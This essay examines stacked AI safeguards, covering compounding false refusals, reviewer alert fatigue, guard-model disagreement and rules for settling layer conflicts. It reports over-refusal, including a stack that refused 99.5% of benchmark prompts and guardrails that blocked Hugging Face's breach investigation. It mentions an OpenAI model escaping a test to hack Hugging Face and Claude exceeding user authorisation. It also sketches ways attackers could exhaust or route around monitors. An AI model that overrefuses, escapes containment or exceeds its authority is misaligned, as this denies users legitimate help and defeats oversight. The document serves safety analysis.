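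The veto formula fails here because it assumes that each layer makes the same decision in the stack as it does alone. Five of the safeguards inspect text and either block it or let it through, but the priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model receives. In the full stack, the aggregator's garbled copies go to a model that the priming prompt has already made more likely to refuse.

Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score reaches 10, and a harmless question about poisons scores 6. The priming prompt and garbling the text each add 3. The model still answers when only one is applied, because the score is 9, but it refuses when both are applied and the score reaches 12, so testing each safeguard separately would miss this refusal.

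Alotaibi and Ahmed say that these two safeguards together cause refusals that neither causes alone, and that the altered generation also changes what the probes read. This explanation is likely but unproven, because they didn't test the pair by itself on harmless prompts. Most of the effect remained without the guard model. The other six safeguards together refused 82 prompts, compared with 56 in their individual tests.

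The researchers also tested the stack on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, which measures unnecessary refusals. The layers' individual results implied a refusal rate of 90%, but the stack refused 99.5% of the prompts (398 of 400).

These figures would be disastrous for a commercial product, but the test was unusually unfavorable. Vicuna-7B is small and, by the standards of 2026, very old. The researchers repeated the study with Llama 2, a model of similar size and age that refused half of the 100 harmless prompts with no added safeguards. With all seven safeguards, it refused everything, so the researchers could learn nothing more about how the safeguards combine.

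Most of the prompts were also difficult by design. The 100 harmless ones were counterparts to harmful requests, and OR-Bench collects prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. The researchers had set the probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, yet with the middle-layer probe, 26 of the 100 harmless prompts were blocked or got no answer. A service whose users mostly ask for recipes and spreadsheet help would refuse far fewer requests.

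The priming prompt also caused many of the extra refusals by itself. With it, Vicuna refused 39 of the 100 prompts instead of eight, and 86% of OR-Bench instead of 16%. It did nothing against the main attack, though it cut the second attack's success from 22% to 7%. A team that tested only against the main attack would probably have removed the prompt, but might have kept it after also testing against the second. System prompts that encourage caution are common, and any safeguard that rewrites a prompt could interact with them in the same way.

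### Ordinary requests and newer models

A team may get much better results by removing poor safeguards before assembling a stack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defenses against 19 attacks. They first measured how much each defense, or combination of defenses, damaged answers to normal instructions. They kept the ones that did the least damage, tested those against attacks, and then combined the best across different stages, such as checking the prompt and checking the answer. Some of these stacks stopped a large share of attacks with little loss of quality.

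This result doesn't contradict Alotaibi and Ahmed, who deliberately kept their seven safeguards fixed, including the ones that did almost nothing against the main attack. The two papers also measure the drawbacks of safeguards differently, since normal instructions rarely come close to a restricted topic. Luo and Han selected their defenses mainly on older models, then checked them on two from 2026, and tested only single-message attacks. Their selection method still seems sensible because it tests the defenses together instead of calculating their combined performance from separate tests.

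*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defenses on harmless traffic only. The defenses are meant to stop attackers from planting false information in an agent's long-term memory. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read five long conversations and answered questions about them. Stacking all four defenses caused no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. One defense used 1.5% more tokens, another used 3.0% more, and the full stack used 4.5% more, the sum of the two.

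Two of the four defenses never flagged anything, so this was a weak test of whether false alarms accumulate. A defense that checked memories before the agent used them removed at least one memory on 15% of the questions, and a reviewer who examined 50 of the removals found good reasons for only two. The agent could usually answer anyway, perhaps because it didn't need the missing memory, so some of these mistakes didn't lower its accuracy. An agent that relied on one crucial memory might fail if the defense removed it.

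Bhowmik also found a more basic problem in how the defenses were combined. The software wrapped each defense around the others, which cut one of them off from the memory it was supposed to check, so that defense failed on every question. The failure was easy to notice because it crashed the program, and Bhowmik fixed it before collecting the results. If the defense had instead approved everything without raising an error, the stack would have appeared to have four working layers and no extra false alarms.

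How well a stack of safeguards works can depend on the model inside it. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), guardrails around agents running a simulated nuclear plant lowered attack success from 27.1% to 20.2% with GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same guardrails raised it from 36.4% to 38.5%, an increase small enough to be chance.

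## Whether people can keep up with the alerts

Safeguards often leave the hardest decisions to a person. An AI judge can refer an agent's action to a reviewer, a monitoring system can send a suspicious account to an employee, and a coding agent can ask its user for approval before running a command. This works only while the person examines each case carefully, and the number of cases depends largely on how often the software raises false alarms.

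### One day's queue

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones sends reviewers 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day. Its precision is 0.09%, or about 1,100 false alerts for each true one.

At two minutes per alert, reviewing the queue would take 42 people eight hours without a break. Each would read 240 alerts a day and see a true one about once a week. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so a supervisor who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice.

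Adding detectors lengthens the queue if each opens its own tickets. Three detectors with the same rates open about 30,000 tickets a day. If they all flag the same requests, merging the tickets for each request (deduplication) brings the queue back to 10,000. But if their false alarms are independent, merging hardly helps, because the 30,000 tickets cover about 29,700 different requests.

The queue is much shorter if a second, independent detector with the same rates must also flag a request before anyone sees the alert. Reviewers then get about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones a day, which one person can read in under four hours, but the system misses roughly one more harmful request a day. The reduction depends on the detectors being independent. If the correlation between their false alarms is 0.25, both flag about 2,600 harmless requests instead of 100.

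So far, the example assumes that reviewers recognise every true alert they receive. Suppose instead that they recognise a share *r*₁ of the true alerts in the long queue and *r*₂ in the short one. They then stop 9*r*₁ harmful requests with one detector and 8.1*r*₂ with two. They therefore stop more with the short queue whenever *r*₁ is less than 90% of *r*₂, so a fairly small loss of attention in the long queue can outweigh the extra requests missed with two detectors.

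### Why people stop responding

One explanation for alert fatigue is that people learn how often alerts are correct and respond to about that share of them, which psychologists call probability matching. If 8% of alerts have proved correct, a reviewer might investigate about 8% of new ones. Unless the reviewer can tell at a glance which alerts are correct, they would miss about 92% of the correct ones.

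Another explanation is overload. A reviewer may trust the system but lack the time or concentration to find the important alert among the others, especially when each case is complicated. Repetition might also dull people's response, so that an alert that works well at first becomes less effective each month.

These explanations suggest different remedies. More accurate detectors should restore trust, while fewer alerts or simpler cases should relieve overload. If people have grown too used to the alerts, changing how they look might help even without making them more accurate.

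Ray and Wilson (2026) define alert fatigue as the dismissal of alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant, but note that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding when it is present. A high dismissal rate isn't sufficient evidence, since a perfect reviewer would also dismiss 99.9% of the queue above.

### Drug alerts and reminders

Medicine has a long record of people responding to automated warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it, and the doctor can accept or override the alert. Override rates ranged from 49% to 96% in a review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts (92.2%) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation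 of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

But doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. The Medina doctors' most common reason for overriding, given in 33% of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27.1%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Doctors therefore said they would follow the advice in about 60% of overrides, although choosing a reason from a menu doesn't show that they did.

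Ancker and colleagues tested the explanations for fatigue against each other. They examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The records covered about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room to detect a further decline.

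Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. How busy clinicians were, measured by their number of patients or visits, made no detectable difference.

If the extra reminders caused the decline, adding one could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. For example, a clinician might get three reminders per visit and accept 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the rate to 14%, and the clinician would then accept 0.56 per visit. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit, so many of these clinicians may already have been past the point where another reminder helped.

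The evidence against growing familiarity as a cause is weaker. Only six new reminders ran long enough to study, and only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak followed by a decline, probably because some patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

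Ancker and colleagues' study was observational, and clinicians who get many reminders may differ from those who get few. The researchers adjusted for how many conditions patients had, but they couldn't check whether any particular override was a mistake. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation. The researchers suspect this result reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take.

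People keep responding to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body processes a group of common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, and the rate stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 96% when the patient had no recorded history of taking such a painkiller but only 40% when the patient did, probably because the warning was less informative for a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble.

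Research on other medical alerts mostly suggests alert fatigue, though much of the evidence is weak. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors; 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Some wards had turned alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance at a single point in time, so the study can't establish cause. A high acceptance rate also doesn't guarantee healthier patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of drug-interaction software on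 patient outcomes as unproven.

### Security analysts

Companies also employ analysts to read alerts about possible intrusions into their networks. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 such analysts and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The sample was small and not random, since the researchers recruited through senior managers and most of the centres were in Britain.

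The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and most of those alerts were *benign triggers*, which analysts distinguish from false alarms. In a benign trigger, the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

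A more accurate detector of the same pattern wouldn't remove such alerts. The reviewer has to know what the customer does. The same is true when a vaccine researcher's virology question correctly triggers a classifier.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common these categories were among 115 million network alerts at an American supercomputing centre from 2018 to 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine, so an equal share would have been at least 2,700 a day each. The team didn't read them all, and from 2020 a router handled some automatically. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks, a lower share than in the worked example.

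Four of the 11 successful attacks during those years were undetectable from the network alerts, so reading the alerts more carefully would not have caught them. Real attacks also take far longer to handle than false alarms. Over two decades of incidents at the centre, investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, so a team that spends all its time clearing the queue has no time for these investigations.

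Distrust of one safeguard can lead people to disable another. In 2013, new software at the American retailer Target detected the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did not act. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say security teams often do this because false alarms make them unwilling to let software act by itself.

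Analysts also shorten the queue themselves by suppressing whole types of alert or skimming for the ones marked severe, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 publications. An attacker who knows this can try to trigger only the types of alert that nobody reads.

### Approving an agent's commands

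Coding agents create a similar queue for their users. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These approvals aren't necessarily careless, since most commands are safe. Users also don't approve everything by reflex, because they rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval.

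The ways people avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

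Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

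| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If testers could also have vetoed commands that the classifier let through, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. Testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

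Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This loss of attention is much larger than the one needed to make the shorter queue better in the worked example. It also suggests that people can tire within a single session even if, as Ancker and colleagues found, they don't steadily lose interest in a particular alert over several months.

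The experiment probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also justifying a product decision, and its account doesn't compare how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped.

Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap.

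### Reviewing flagged accounts

Reviewers at an AI company may have to decide whether to suspend a customer, so their mistakes can do more harm. If each flag in the worked example came from a different account and the company suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 1,100 innocent customers for each harmful one. If it reported customers to the police based on a single flag, it would be wrong just as often. If a tenth of the wrongly suspended customers appealed, reviewers would get 1,000 more cases a day.

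Waiting for several flags on the same account helps, but a simple count penalises heavy users. If the classifier falsely flags 1% of harmless requests at random, an innocent customer who sends 100 requests has about a 0.3% chance of collecting five or more flags, while one who sends 1,000 has a 97% chance.

Reviewers could rank accounts by the share of requests flagged instead of the number, but some harmless accounts trigger more false alarms than others. If a classifier flags a fifth of a security researcher's harmless requests, that researcher will still rank near the top. Verifying professionals in advance would help, because the reviewer would then know why the account looks unusual.

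The studies of clinicians, network analysts and coding testers don't measure how well people who review flagged conversations at AI companies keep up, and those reviewers may do better or worse. Microsoft's reviewers mainly see cases that its AI models couldn't settle, so they may handle far fewer cases than a network analyst handles alerts, but those cases are probably harder. To judge how well such reviewers cope, we would need to know how many cases each person handles, how many flags they uphold and how many of their decisions are reversed on appeal.

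### What each remedy loses

Most remedies shorten the queue by hiding some alerts from people, so they risk hiding a true alert. Field evidence is limited. Only a small share of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed tested a system in a working security centre, and most of the successes in medicine were at single sites.

Deduplication loses the least when later alerts only repeat the first. In Ancker and colleagues' study, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert also overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, so suppressing those repeats would have changed almost nothing. For reminders about recommended care, they overrode 87.9% of the repeats, so suppressing them would have lost about one accepted reminder for every eight repeats removed.

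Merging alerts from different detectors can also discard useful evidence. In the worked example, a request flagged by one detector has a 0.09% chance of being harmful, compared with about 7.5% for a request flagged by two independent detectors. The merged ticket should therefore record how many detectors fired.

Some systems go further and group alerts that are similar but not identical. DeepCASE compares the events that preceded each alert and groups similar sequences, so an analyst can judge each group as a whole. Ndichu and colleagues report that DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by about 90% while very rarely underestimating a risk. But it needs time to learn what normal groups look like, and an attacker might in theory add events that make an attack resemble a harmless group. One wrong judgement could then clear every alert in the group.

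Ranking keeps all the alerts but puts the most suspicious first. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that scores each alert by its severity, the number and variety of alerts on the same machine at about the same time, and how rare and irregularly timed that type of alert is. Across eight sets of alerts, the method ranked a true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone.

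The new ranking also beat severity in the two sets where true alerts were rarest. In one set, with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top 10% of the new ranking contained 43 of the true ones, compared with an average of 28.6 when alerts were ranked by severity. In the other, the top 10% contained 50 of 51 true alerts under the new ranking and 7.7 under severity, which was hardly better than the roughly five expected from a random order. Reviewers would still read mostly false alerts. In the first set, about 95% of the alerts in the new ranking's top 10% were false.

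The best version of this ranking uses alerts from both before and after the one it scores, which can mean waiting half an hour. That may be acceptable for an investigation, but it is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database. Using only earlier alerts avoids the delay but makes the ranking noticeably worse. An attacker could also spread out the steps of an attack so that they don't appear together. Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. Uetz and colleagues didn't test whether analysts felt less fatigued or trusted the ranking enough to leave the lower-ranked alerts unread.

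Automated first review removes more of the work, and Anthropic has published figures on how often it misses dangerous actions. Claude Code's auto mode runs a fast filter followed by a slower check. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, adding the slower check raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

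In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the command as one the user had agreed to. A careful user would know they hadn't agreed, but in auto mode they never see the command. Anthropic therefore says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Referring only the doubtful cases to a person keeps some of that judgement, if the person is paying attention. In Yang's tests of checks on agent actions, one AI judge referred 47 harmful actions for review. If reviewers stopped these at the same rate as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about six. They would probably do better, since a rare referral marked as suspicious should get more attention than one of many routine prompts.

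An alert budget limits how many alerts each person receives, but it does little good unless the alerts are ranked well. Suppose the service in the worked example has only four reviewers, who can read 960 of the 10,009 alerts. If they read alerts in the order they arrive, they will find an average of 0.9 of the nine true alerts a day. If the company first ranks the alerts as well as Uetz and colleagues did in their most difficult set, the reviewers could find almost all nine.

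Attackers could also exploit a budget by sending enough convincing decoys to use up a day's reading. The alerts left unread are hard to check, too. If four true alerts were hidden among 9,000 unread ones, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them. The company can learn how well its reviewers spot harm by planting known harmful cases in the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many they catch.

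## What happens when layers disagree

Two layers can disagree even when both work as intended. Software settles most disagreements in moments by applying a preset rule, without involving a reviewer, and the user sees only the result.

### Why layers disagree

Some layers disagree because they apply different written policies. Engineers at Red Hat (2026) built an assistant that helps employees replace old laptops. They put Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier that checks text against 14 categories of harmful content, in front of the assistant. The assistant had to look up employees' details, but Llama Guard flagged the lookups as privacy violations. It also flagged ordinary technical recommendations as specialised advice, a category meant for subjects such as medicine and law. Llama Guard's policy covers harm in general, while the assistant followed the rules of an IT department, where looking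 up a colleague's ID number is routine.

Layers also disagree because they examine different parts of an exchange. An output classifier may cut off a model's answer partway. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide, the user receives a one-word greeting before a classifier ends the response and returns the category "cyber". The model had only the prompt when it began, but the classifier can also read what the model has written since.

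Red Hat's assistant invited an employee to ask about replacing a laptop, but when the employee typed "refresh laptop", it replied that it couldn't answer. PromptGuard, a second classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, had caused the block. The engineers had divided the conversation into 19 steps, each with its own short prompt, to help smaller models work reliably. One of these prompts tells the model to use no tools and reply with a single word. PromptGuard received an internal prompt of this kind instead of the employee's message and labelled it unsafe with a confidence of 0.9965.

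The engineers believe their prompts looked like injection attempts, which is plausible because both give a model blunt orders. They had not yet fixed the problem, partly because the narrow steps already made the assistant hard to misuse. The same fault could affect companies that check traffic at a gateway between the app and the model, where the user's words are harder to separate from the rest of the prompt.

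Two layers that apply the same policy to the same text can still disagree if their thresholds differ. If both estimate a 30% chance that a request is harmful, a classifier set to block at 20% stops it and one set to block at 50% lets it through. A model's trained refusal has no published threshold, but it can be stricter than a classifier. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the model often refused jailbreak prompts that the input filter had let through. The output filter then had only a refusal to check, so it seemed to catch almost nothing.

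Finally, companies update layers at different times. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several generations of Llama Guard on the same examples. On social-media messages, the share of harmful examples flagged rose from 36% with version 2 to 49% with the larger version 3 model and 55% with version 4. On violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, the share fell from 60% to 25% and then 3%. If a company upgraded only this classifier, it would disagree with the main model on different requests than before, even though the main model was the same.

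An update can also change what a layer receives. In *Spike*, an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, engineers noted that newer versions of the software running their safeguards seemed to pass the entire conversation to a check they had been using to validate questions. A check designed for single questions might then keep flagging something the user wrote ten messages earlier.

### How far guard models differ on the same prompts

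Unit 42 tested the input filters of three unnamed cloud platforms on 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded in earlier research. It used the same underlying model throughout and set every filter to its strictest level. It finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the platforms may have changed since.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreak prompts blocked |
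|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 65 of 123 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 112 of 123 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 114 of 123 (93%) |

Vendors evidently mean different things by "strictest". Platform 3 blocked two more attacks than Platform 2 but also 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code.

Different thresholds can't explain all of this. If the three filters measured the same thing and differed only in their thresholds, the stricter ones would block everything the most lenient one blocked. But the one harmless prompt that Platform 1 blocked, a request to review code, got through both of the others. A company that ran all three filters and blocked any prompt that at least one of them flagged would therefore refuse between 132 and 138 of the harmless prompts.

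Kang and colleagues' comparison is much larger, with 19 guard models and more than 100,000 examples. They collected over 150 written policies from sources such as technology companies, bar associations and financial regulators, and used language models to write examples that broke particular rules. They had each example rewritten into a harmless one on the same topic. These close pairs are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. The table gives the share of harmful examples that five of the guard models flagged in three subject areas.

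| Guard model | Cybersecurity | Finance | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B), IBM | 90% | 86% | 55% |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 90% | 76% | 33% |
| Bedrock Guardrail, Amazon | 80% | 53% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta | 76% | 61% | 29% |
| Azure Content Safety, Microsoft | 2% | 0% | 0.1% |

Microsoft's figures probably reflect its policy more than the quality of its classifier. The classifier's main categories don't include financial crime, so it isn't designed to flag a request for help with insider trading. If a bank used this filter alongside one trained on financial rules, the two would disagree about nearly every request for help with fraud, even though both were working as designed.

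A high catch rate can also conceal a high false-alarm rate. Kang and colleagues report an F1 score for each model, which combines precision with the share of harmful examples caught. If a test set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and a model flags a share *r* of the harmful ones and *f* of the harmless ones, then:

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*)

In cybersecurity, Granite Guardian had an F1 of 0.85 and Llama Guard 4 had 0.835. Solving for *f* gives false-alarm rates of very roughly 22% for Granite Guardian and 6% for Llama Guard 4. These are estimates because the published scores seem to average over many kinds of risk. Still, the two models clearly make different tradeoffs. Overall, Kang and colleagues found that guard models tend to miss harm rather than raise false alarms. Red Hat's engineers had the opposite experience, so the balance on a benchmark may not hold in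 a particular workplace.

These differences persist in newer models. Even two layers running the same model could disagree, since one Claude judge in Yang's study had very different false-alarm rates in two runs with different instructions.

### Agents stopped in the middle of a repair

A disagreement does more damage when an agent is partway through a task. The engineer whose Claude Code session stopped during a one-line repair already knew about the flaw, and the block left him without help fixing it. In the November 2026 post, techtipsy also describes trouble checking whether published exploits would work against his own services. Claude sent him to an older model, which he says resisted too.

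Someone repairing a flaw in their own product can attack it to prove that the flaw exists or is gone. A layer that checks the whole task would classify this work as a repair, but one that checks each command separately might classify it only as an attack. His post doesn't establish which layer stopped the work.

Long tasks also give the layers more chances to disagree. If a safeguard wrongly blocks one harmless step in 1,000, and each block ends the task, an agent that takes 300 steps has about a 26% chance of being stopped before it finishes. The chance would be higher for security work, where many steps are close to restricted content.

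Restarting a conversation can lose work. Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the turn that triggered a classifier, or to clear the conversation, because refusals will otherwise continue. Starting again matters little in a chat about snake venom, but an agent that has spent an hour reading a company's code loses the context it has gathered, unless the developer saved it elsewhere, and may leave files half edited.

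A larger case began in July 2026, when an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an August article by the security researcher David Bianco, reports that Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help investigate the breach and that switching to another model delayed the response.

Hugging Face published the original account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, before it knew whose model had attacked it. Its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, but this required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours, whereas such work would usually take days.

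Hugging Face doesn't mention any delay from switching, so Bianco's claim is plausible but goes beyond his source. Later reports disagree about which models were involved. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) refers to one unnamed American model, while DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face attributes the blocks to "safety guardrails", which could mean a classifier, the model's own refusal or both.

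Bianco calls guardrails a bug when they get in the way of a security team, and wants the customer to have the final say over what its AI may do. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have their own capable model tested and ready before an attack, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving the company. The incident better supports Hugging Face's narrower advice, because it shows that a block can occur at a bad time but not how often that happens. Bianco points out that few companies could copy this solution at short notice, because running such models is Hugging Face's business.

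### Three rules for settling a conflict

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when several policies applied to one request to open a file. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is a standard for expressing such policies and combining their results. Each policy returns "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if it doesn't cover the request, or "Indeterminate" if something goes wrong. Three of the standard's rules are especially useful for safeguard stacks:

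- Deny-overrides: a single Deny blocks the request, whatever the other policies return. This is the any-layer veto.
- Permit-overrides: a single Permit allows the request, whatever the other policies return.
- First-applicable: the system checks the policies in a fixed order and follows the first one that covers the request.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a flaw that exposes a customer database. Only two layers apply. The account check returns Permit because the developer has approval for defensive security work, and the input classifier returns Deny because the request explains how the flaw works. If a thief steals the developer's account and sends a request with the same wording, hoping to learn how to exploit the flaw in somebody else's system, both layers return the same decisions as before.

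| Rule | Developer's repair | Thief's request | Error the rule favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Blocked | Blocked | False refusals |
| Permit-overrides | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Misses |
| First-applicable, account check first | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Misses, if the account check is too trusting |
| First-applicable, classifier first | Blocked | Blocked | False refusals, if the classifier is too strict |

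None of the rules gets both cases right, because a rule can only combine the decisions it receives. The system needs more evidence, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, to distinguish the developer from the thief.

Permit-overrides is safe only if "no objection" and "Permit" remain separate answers. Most classifiers look for harm and cannot establish that a request is legitimate. If an output classifier returned Permit whenever it found nothing wrong, it would override every objection from the input classifier that it did not share. The system would then block a request only when both classifiers flagged it, instead of when either did. This would reduce false alarms but, in the earlier two-layer example, produce 19 times as many misses.

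First-applicable has a similar problem, because the second layer is never consulted if the first always returns Permit or Deny. The first layer must therefore be able to return NotApplicable for cases it doesn't cover. An account check, for instance, could return Permit for approved security professionals and NotApplicable for everyone else, leaving decisions about ordinary users to the classifier.

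Layers also crash or time out, and the rules differ in how they handle that. Under deny-overrides in XACML 3.0, if one policy permits a request and another that might have denied it fails, the result is Indeterminate, and someone still has to decide what the system does next. Two other rules in the standard always give a definite answer. Permit-unless-deny blocks a request if any layer objects and otherwise allows it, so it can allow a request that a crashed layer would have blocked. Deny-unless-permit allows a request if any layer approves and otherwise blocks it, so a crash alone can't let a request through, but a single mistaken approval is enough.

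Both patterns exist in deployed systems. Microsoft's content filter behaves like permit-unless-deny because it lets requests through when it times out. OpenAI's advice to refuse an agent's action when its reviewer is unavailable works like deny-unless-permit, with the reviewer as the only layer that can approve. If the developer's repair arrived while the classifier was down, the first system would allow it and the second would make the developer wait.

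The standard also lets people write their own rules, and Red Hat's engineers in effect did so for Llama Guard. Their software ignores flags in any category on a list of exceptions. For the laptop assistant, the list includes privacy, specialised advice, misuse of code tools and self-harm. Self-harm is on the list because common words of confirmation were triggering that flag. The exceptions made the assistant usable, but if an employee in distress wrote to it about suicide, this layer would no longer respond.

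Providers' verification programmes also mix the rules. Approval of an account overrides some of the classifier's flags, but a few prohibitions, such as Anthropic's on extortion, still apply to everyone. For the repair request, this works better than any of the three pure rules, because the developer's approval can settle doubts about ordinary security work, while someone who steals the account still can't get help with the worst uses.

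Customers can also change the rule from outside. Bianco suggests a gateway that detects refusals and sends those prompts to a smaller, unrestricted model under the customer's control. This creates permit-overrides across the two models, whatever rule the first provider applies. It would have let Hugging Face's investigation continue, but it would also let an attacker continue. Bianco notes that getting the second model to interpret a prompt the same way as the first is technically difficult. If they interpret it differently, an agent that switches models halfway through a repair could finish a different job from the one it started.

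### What users and developers learn about a block

In September 2025, developers whose requests triggered one of Anthropic's streaming classifiers got a refusal marker and no further message. By late 2026, the response also included a policy category and a sentence of explanation. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback*, an unofficial summary of the company's documentation, lists four categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing models, and attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning. The category for competing models enforces Anthropic's commercial terms, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean a classifier suspected danger to the public.

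These codes help a developer choose what to do next. Anthropic usually recommends retrying a refused request on another model, but for the category on internal reasoning it tells developers to change the prompt instead. But a category can't show why two layers disagreed. A request might be labeled "cyber" because the user asked for malware, because the classifier has a wide safety margin, or because it read the wrong text.

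It also helps developers to know which layer acted. They can adjust a guardrail they configured, but if the model provider's classifier acted, they can only reword the request, retry it elsewhere or apply for different access. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate codes for a safety filter, a guardrail policy and a streaming classifier.

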